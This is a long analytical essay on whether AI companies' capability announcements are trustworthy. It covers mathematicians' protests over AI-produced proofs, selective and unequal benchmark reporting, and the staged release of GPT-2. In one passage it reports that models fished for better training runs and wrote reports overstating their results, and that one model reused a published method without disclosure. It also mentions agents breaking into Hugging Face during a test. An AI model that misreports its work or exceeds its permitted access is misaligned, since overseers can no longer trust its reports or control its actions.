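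The last possibility is that people sincerely believe their claims about AI and also happen to benefit from them. *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes people who began with mild statements about danger, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist over time. Investors may add to the effect by giving the most money to founders who expect the most from AI, which would leave believers running the largest companies.

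The best evidence that people sincerely hold a belief is that they held it before they could profit from it, or that they keep acting on it when doing so hurts their interests. OpenAI lost time when it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and presumably also when it put off its share offering, though a company can have several reasons to delay a listing. Anthropic seems less willing to make such sacrifices alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

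This evidence suggests that frontier developers are more likely to believe their warnings than to be using them to deceive. That is only slightly reassuring, because people check welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones, so a sincere company can still publish a misleading system card.

### Why a motive is not a refutation

OpenAI had strong financial reasons to want good news on 20 May, but the conjecture is false regardless. A financial motive gives a company reason to announce a result whether or not it is true, so readers can't tell from the motive whether the result is correct.

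A company's motive changes how much its announcement counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 30% of the time about a harmless one, hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate of danger from 50% to 75%. If it would warn just as often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 50%. So even a reader who takes the most cynical view has no grounds to conclude that the model is harmless, and has to look for other evidence.

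People who skipped that step have sometimes been wrong. In 2024 Thais treated claims that language models could reason as largely unsupported, citing among other things their poor scores on ConceptARC, a set of abstract puzzles. Two years later Astra scored well on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. In April 2026 the Quanta Magazine essay dismissed frightening stories about AI as "marketing copy", and its author was convinced that AI systems would not trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown unless someone told them to. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in showed that the danger was real, though not that AI systems want to survive.

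*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, itself critical of the industry, makes a related complaint. It agrees that marketing departments and journalists spread misinformation, but considers the word "hype" dangerously inadequate for understanding what is going on. For example, if an employer uses AI to cut wages, workers are worse off if the system works than if it fails.

However, a claim can still be hype even if the technology later arrives. Elon Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but anyone who planned around his statement would have waited years for one. He claimed more than the evidence supported at the time.

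## The case that publicity damages scholarly standards

Musk's claim about self-driving cars went beyond the evidence. Some researchers also think a company can harm research by the way it announces a true and important result. Mathematics is a good field for examining this objection, because a formal proof settles whether the result is true.

Suppose a company posts a correct proof of a famous conjecture on its website, with few references and no explanation of the main idea. Everyone now knows the conjecture is true, but mathematicians who could use the method elsewhere can't find it in the text, and the people whose earlier work made the proof possible go unnamed. A student who was halfway to a clearer proof may give up, since there is little credit for coming second. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston on what such a proof lacks: "The product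 of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. It appeared on 2 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but work on it began in September 2025, when around 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University. Sixteen of them, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, then spent eight months on the text and asked other mathematicians for comments. Michael Harris, one of the sixteen, wrote in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner (2026), that their relations to AI were "extremely varied". Another, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, said in Scientific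 American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that he had perhaps never seen so much debate over such a short text.

The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global body, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported more than 130 signatories at publication, and the declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,487.

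The working group names five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proof gives certainty and shows why a result is true | AI produces convincing but faulty arguments, which strain the system of review. Formal proofs can also go wrong in the translation between human and computer versions |
| Named authors take credit for results and answer for errors | Models reproduce published ideas without citing them, and companies train some models on work they had no right to use |
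| Anyone can check an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding may favour the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of people who lack access or object to the companies |
| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before that evaluation can happen |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and develop the judgement to do so | Companies' involvement may steer research towards problems that suit AI |

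The third pair fits together loosely, since the value is openness and the threat concerns careers. They are connected because, if competitive results require a company's private model, researchers without access to it can neither produce nor repeat those results.

The fourth threat concerns announcements most directly. The working group objects that companies seek publicity "on market timelines". A company can announce a result when it suits its business, which may be before specialists have had time to understand the proof. The group expects that readers will often have no paper to evaluate, and that news reports will give the AI system too much credit and the mathematicians it relied on too little. The public may also take one solved problem as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general, although a proof about points in a plane is weak evidence that a chatbot will give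 sound legal advice.

Portegies gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that the system had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. Journals are slow for everyone, so the company wasn't responsible for all of that delay, but it could have posted a preprint at any time.

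Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who attended the Leiden workshop, didn't sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he considers the fourth threat less serious than some of the others because there is "no shortage of people" who publicly correct overhyped results. This is a good reply when the company has published the proof, since specialists can then see what is new in it. It is weaker when the company has withheld its method or the number of attempts. Corrections can also come late, as with the story about GPT-4 and the captcha.

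### What the declaration asks for

The working group asks only that authors include a section in each paper listing the AI systems, other software and computing resources they used. It holds authors who use AI to a higher standard of attribution than those who don't. Because models are bad at citing their sources, these authors should look for the earlier work behind a result and say in the paper if they can't trace it. The group also says that credit and responsibility should go only to humans.

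The group wants professional organisations to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, which press releases and blog posts may support but can't replace. For results obtained with AI, organisations might also require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission. The group advises politicians "Don't believe the hype" and asks them to consult mathematicians instead of relying on press releases.

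The group admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions, so it asks the people who work with the companies to hold those collaborations to at least the standards mathematicians expect of each other. Mathematicians have some leverage because a company that wants the public to believe in a mathematical breakthrough usually needs respected mathematicians to explain it.

The demand for peer review is the least convincing of these. Scientific American reported that journal editors already receive more AI-written proofs than they can vet, and companies' results would lengthen the queue. Gowers points out that mathematicians now share almost everything as preprints, with journals adding "a little extra mark of prestige", and he would be glad if a flood of AI papers forced the system to change. While a company waits for a journal, someone else may spend months on a problem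 it has already solved. Disclosure doesn't require a journal, since a company could list its attempts, computing costs and sources in a blog post on the day of the announcement.

### The Fields Medallists' statement

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They included Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao, who posted the text on his blog. Tao regretted that they had no time for the kind of consultation that produced the Leiden Declaration. He had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. By September, he was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" (Howlett, 2026, *25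 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

Hairer (2026) reported in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September. So many signatures in eleven days show the worry is widespread, but they don't show what share of mathematicians hold it, because those who disagreed had no statement to sign.

The medallists argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy used to work because a solution reliably signalled new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If an AI system can produce the solution directly, that discussion and simplification may never happen. The medallists add that companies often announce solutions in a rush, which leaves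 no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. They still accept that AI could speed up real understanding.

People can also learn from a problem they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the differences between neighbouring cubes (1, 8, 27, 64) and got 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 12 and 18, and the next difference is 6. He found that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives the constant n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which for cubes is 6). This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them later at school.

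Gowers agrees with the medallists about this but didn't sign. Some mathematicians, including him, care a great deal about solving problems and value understanding partly as a way to solve them, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models but had never paid him.

The statement contains two complaints, one about how companies announce results and one about how many problems they solve. On the first, Martin Hairer, who signed the statement, criticises recent company releases for "abject levels of scholarship and only minimal presentation effort". A company could fix both faults by spending more time on each paper, but even a well-written proof removes a problem that students might have learned from. Publicity worsens this loss only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to pursue the most famous problems.

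### Mathematicians who reject parts of the protest

The Association for Human Mathematics, which launched the same week, goes further than the medallists. According to its *Members* page, members promise not to supply AI companies with labour, knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-written mathematical texts. They can also promise not to use AI in their own research. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reported that 654 of the association's 1,008 members had made this optional promise by 21 October.

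On 6 October OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics, with results on 372 problems. The Association for Human Mathematics replied the next day in its *Statements* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls it "totally untenable" to object to companies solving open problems with AI (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). He thinks the objection serves "various mathematicians' narrow career interests" and includes no argument that restraint would benefit the public. He adds that anyone may solve mathematical problems, even a hated corporation, and that nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers have models this capable. He compares the association's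 complaint to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those strange identities.

Aaronson is a little unfair to the association, which did appeal to the public interest by saying that research norms keep mathematics trustworthy. But it didn't explain how a correct proof makes mathematics less trustworthy, and nobody has ever needed permission to prove a theorem. The comparison with Ramanujan is also incomplete, because he didn't send Hardy hundreds of papers at once to promote a product.

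Aaronson's post also contains some of the best evidence for the milder complaint about presentation. One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had long worked towards proving it. A computer had checked the proof, but she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. When she asked GPT-6 Astra about one step, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. So AI may help readers follow a badly written paper, but OpenAI could have used it to write a clearer one before the release. Moshkovitz also thought there was a lot to learn from the proof, and Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

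Other critics doubt that the medallists describe mathematics accurately. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages. Nguyen works for a company that builds AI systems, but his examples are sound. They show that mathematics can survive some proofs that no single person understands, though not that it could survive if most proofs were like that.

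### Knowledge or profession?

Aaronson's charge of self-interest is fair for only some norms. One way to tell which is to ask who loses when a company ignores the norm. Hiding a method or publishing an unreadable proof hurts anyone who wants to build on the result, even an engineer with no interest in mathematical careers. But if a company solves a problem a year before a professor would have, the professor loses and most other people benefit.

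Several norms both help readers and give credit to authors. A citation leads readers to the ideas behind a proof and builds the reputation of whoever had them. Naming an author gives readers someone to hold responsible for errors, though a formal proof makes that less necessary. Gowers thinks the ownership of theorems may eventually disappear, and that people might mind this no more than they mind that most stars have no name. If one person gets an AI system to solve a problem and another explains the solution so that others can learn from it, he would give the explainer most of the credit.

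A profession also preserves knowledge, so its interests aren't merely selfish. Gowers imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books would survive, but people would need decades to learn to use them properly. He fears that AI could have a similar effect over a decade or two if young people no longer see a reason to train as mathematicians. This seems to be the most serious argument on the protesters' side, but it is a forecast, and neither declaration includes data on whether students are leaving.

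Mathematicians could prevent some of this harm themselves. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich and the other critic published by Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have spent decades hiring people by counting their papers. He finds it strange to build that system and then blame machines for being good at producing papers. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, similarly objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators.

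The protesters have a strong case for requesting references, readable proofs and full disclosure, which a large company can easily provide and which help everyone who uses the result. Their case for asking companies to leave open problems alone is much weaker.

### Where the three views disagree about facts

Evidence can't settle how much a theorem is worth if nobody understands it, but the cases for and against current announcements also rest on factual assumptions. Supporters of early warning and staged release assume that developers describe their models accurately and that holding a model back protects people. Critics who see the announcements as advertising doubt both, and they assume that announcements change what the public expects. The protesting mathematicians assume that companies fail to credit earlier work and that specialists can't check results as fast as companies release them.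 Everyone's case depends on how much access outside researchers have to the models, because researchers without access must rely on the company's account of what its model can do.

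## Are the capability claims accurate?

Early warnings help people only if developers describe their models accurately. In July 2024, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan asked *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* and answered "Of course not", though he found that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct" and that outright fraud is rare. Accurate scores can still mislead people who use them to answer bigger questions, such as which company is ahead or whether a model could do their job.

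### How a table of true scores can mislead

Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish. Chan noticed that OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for its rival model, Claude 3 Opus. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four.

Baack and colleagues found 231 different benchmarks in eleven developers' 2025 announcements. Of these, 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular, a school mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and Elon Musk's xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

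Many developers also write their own tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer helped create and then used on its own models, ten of them by OpenAI. A company may need a private test because the public ones are already in models' training data, but outsiders can't repeat it. In the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, eight rows are labeled "Internal".

Developers seem to keep citing benchmarks after faults become known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. It estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's announcements came after the review. Other benchmarks have problems too. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed eight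 benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, called three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Baack and colleagues covered a single year, and one of them did the initial sorting of benchmarks into categories. Their counts show what developers advertise but not why. A company selling a coding model, for example, has an innocent reason to report coding tests.

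Developers can also test their own model under better conditions than those used for rival models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, when told to reason step by step. It compared this with scores that rival models got without that instruction. Chan points out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so a fair comparison would have reduced OpenAI's lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption to OpenAI's comparison disclosed how OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o, but not that the other models had not been given the same instruction.

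Anthropic had made a different unequal comparison when it launched Opus. It compared Opus with the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found both scores. Chan thought the comparison was poor, but he agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because Opus seemed slightly better to him in use.

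Astra's launch table contains a larger example, in which OpenAI listed scores of 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. In a footnote, OpenAI says it ran Astra with its own harness, and it mentions no custom harness for Opus. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about twice Opus's score, not more than three times as the table suggests.

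OpenAI had a reasonable case for using its own harness. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) explains that the official one discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper to run, at $18,817 against $26,098 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*), so the higher score didn't come from spending more. But if better software shows what a model can really do, rival models should have been tested with it too.

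The number of attempts matters as well. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in four tries is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 76%.

A model's repeated attempts are not fully independent, because it tends to succeed and fail on the same problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 extremely hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems overall. If it had had the same one-in-eight chance of solving every problem in each run, the expected total would have been about eleven. An announcement could truthfully report 13% for one run, or 17% for problems solved at least once in two runs. OpenAI says its scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it tried several settings for how long the model reasons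 and reported the best score.

Contamination usually makes a model look too good, but it can also hide progress from one model to the next. On the original version of the hacking test ExploitBench, Astra did somewhat better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 78.5%. When OpenAI switched to newer flaws, Astra's score dropped to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%, which means Astra succeeded about seven times as often.

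### How much a small lead proves

The launch tables for Astra contain no error bars. These show how far a score might have moved if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of that movement, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose one model scores 90% on a test of 200 questions and another scores 92%. The standard errors of these scores are 2.1 and 1.9 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.9 points. The actual gap of two points is smaller than that, and two equally good models would differ by at least two points almost half the time. To distinguish 90% from 92% by the usual 95% standard, a tester would need nearly 1,600 questions.

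This calculation treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. They actually answer the same ones, so a tester can learn more by looking at where they disagree. The second model got four more questions right. In the best case for it, the models disagreed on only four questions and it got all four right. Even that could be chance, since four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. If the models disagreed on 20 questions and the second model got 12 of them right to the first model's 8, the evidence would be weaker still.

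Companies advertise small leads. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a new record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the new model scored 88.8 and the previous one 88.0. On a test of 200 questions, that difference would be fewer than two questions. AIME 2025, the favourite benchmark in 2025 announcements, has only 30 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of more than five points.

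Some outside testers publish the uncertainty in their results. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and gives a 90% interval for each model's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so o3 is probably better, but not certainly.

Statistical choices can also make a model look weaker than it is. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 would help people make biological weapons, it divided the work into five stages and measured the effect on each. It then corrected for running five separate tests, which requires stronger evidence from each one, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that adding them together would have shown a significant benefit for people who already had some expertise. If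 he is right, OpenAI passed up a result that could have promoted GPT-4 by making it seem dangerous.

### o3 and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians and kept unpublished to prevent contamination. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that other models scored below 2% and that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted by BusinessGhana). In those settings, the model does much more computing per question than usual.

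A month later, Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", because OpenAI had paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set of 50 when it published this account, after the o3 demonstration.

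Epoch's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it in time for the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. According to The Decoder, most had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that drew attention to the funding, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not train on them. OpenAI may well have kept to it, but people who heard about the record score in December did not know that its credibility depended on a verbal agreement.

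OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch published its own result on 18 April, which was about 10%, 15 points lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. On tests of those sizes, the gap is about four times its standard error, so chance can't account for it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used better supporting software or more computing power. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model, adapted for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

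OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's, so the company hadn't lied about o3. Chen had mentioned the computing settings on stage. But most people remembered the 25% figure, which no customer could get from the o3 that OpenAI sold.

Epoch later added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to the original three tiers. OpenAI's models improved on it quickly.

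| Model | Problems | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | Original set | Over 25% | OpenAI |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Original set | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | Tier 4 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | Tier 4 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tier 4, revised | 97.6% | OpenAI |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the FrontierMath solutions it owns, the models should do better on the problems those solutions cover than on the ones Epoch AI holds out. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the two sets. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had full access to and 42% of the held-out problems. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had full access to and 55% of the held-out problems. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they point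 in opposite directions, so training on the solutions probably didn't produce the score.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the problems had become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch had revised the benchmark in June. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch bases its main scores on the 41 private ones. Astra's score of 97.6% therefore corresponds to 40 problems, and the 87.8% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 corresponds to 36. Astra's lead of almost ten points is a difference of four problems, which is weak evidence, comparable to the four coin tosses above. Astra's improvement over GPT-5 Pro, which scored 13%, is far too large to be explained by luck or the revision.

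The sceptics of early 2025 were right about the missing disclosure and about the product on sale. But less than two years later, there was decisive evidence against the broader claim that AI's mathematical ability was mostly marketing.

### Llama 4 and the Leaderboard Illusion

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 had a similar problem, because the model with the impressive score differed from the one people could use. The score came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417, putting it in second place.

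Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, as small print in the announcement acknowledged, but it published the weights of a different version. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They then tested the published version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

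Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and then publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would on average come out about 20 points above its true level.

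The largest companies also received more data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. To see how much the data could help, they trained a model on increasing amounts of it. The model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The Arena's operators disputed some of the calculations and defended private testing as a way for companies to find out which version people prefer. The advantage from a lucky score also shrinks as people continue to vote on the published model. Those later votes don't help if the company publishes a different model from the one it tested, as Meta did, or if readers remember only the rating on launch day. Researchers depended on the Arena too. Baack and colleagues chose their eleven developers partly by Arena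 performance.

### From benchmark scores to research work

Even an accurate score on a fair test may be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they apply to employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person who handed in any of their results would have had to revise or redo it.

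Some of the mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the tested models so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues say the gap between such work and the same models' benchmark scores exists partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests. But the researchers also saw progress. They had to drop a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

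Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank the models differently in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They put GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. A claim to have the world's best model is therefore incomplete unless the company specifies what the model is best at.

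The boldest current claims concern AI research. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a loosely worded request. Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task, asking Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

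Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of its improvement, but Sol's method slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models wrote reports that made them look more successful than they were. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left its own out. Singh and colleagues found companies using the same trick on the Arena.

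This is strong evidence that the two models couldn't reliably invent a new method and report it honestly on their own. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with people, because Owen and Bye used only one human technique for comparison and chose it after it had succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would also fail to discover anything as good. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's story about Luna, since a model can apply known methods well without being able to invent new ones.

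The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its results. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published technique without disclosing it. This suggests that implementing a research idea is still hard for these models even when they have been trained on it.

Epoch has a financial link to OpenAI through FrontierMath, and its staff have an interest in not being replaceable. But it published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, and it describes the errors specifically enough that other researchers could look for them elsewhere.

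### Wrong claims and early claims

A claim is wrong if it was false when the company made it. It is early if it was true only of a model that people couldn't yet use, or if it predicted something that happened later. Critics and companies both tend to confuse the two, as they did with a claim about the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open problems.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site marked a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that had already been published. Weil deleted the post.

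The search was useful. Mathematicians often use different words for the same idea, so old solutions can be hard to find, and the results let Bloom correct his list. Weil would have been right to announce that GPT-5 had found ten forgotten solutions, but he credited it with solving open problems, which is a different and much rarer ability.

Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. Weil's post was still wrong, because GPT-5 hadn't solved the ten problems. But his mistake wasn't a good reason to expect AI to take decades to solve such problems.

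Meta's claim about Llama 4 was wrong for users' purposes, because the rating didn't come from the published model. OpenAI's claim about o3 was early. The company had a system that scored over 25%, and within two years it was selling much stronger ones. An engineer choosing a model in April 2025 needed to know that the o3 on sale scored about 10%, but the 25% figure would have been more useful to a university planning its mathematics courses for the following years.

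## Does holding a model back protect people or advertise it?

Outsiders could check the claims about o3 and Llama 4 because OpenAI and Meta eventually released the models. When a developer withholds a model and says it is dangerous, outsiders can't easily check that claim. But OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 left enough evidence to examine whether each restriction protected people or mainly advertised the model.

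### GPT-2 and a forecast of misuse

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the training code or data.

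Academic researchers couldn't run the full GPT-2 model, but OpenAI had shown it to journalists before the announcement. The Guardian reported how it continued the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A reporter can show that a model sometimes writes well but can't easily measure how often it does. OpenAI acknowledged that it had hand-picked its published samples and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable.

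Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. Even an ordinary model gets more attention if its maker calls it dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if researchers consider how people might misuse the models they release.

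OpenAI's decision also went against the norm of sharing models, and it kept other researchers from checking the model just as the company made an alarming claim.

OpenAI offered little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. It had samples of fluent text and good benchmark scores, but it cited no test of whether readers believed the model's articles. It acknowledged its doubts, calling the decision to hold the model back an experiment and saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that some researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

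### What nine months of delay achieved

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted the term "staged release", published a larger version of GPT-2, and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security. MIT Technology Review reported that the smallest version had about 8% as many parameters as the full model. Each later version was roughly two to three times the size of the one before. The last column of the table shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

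| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

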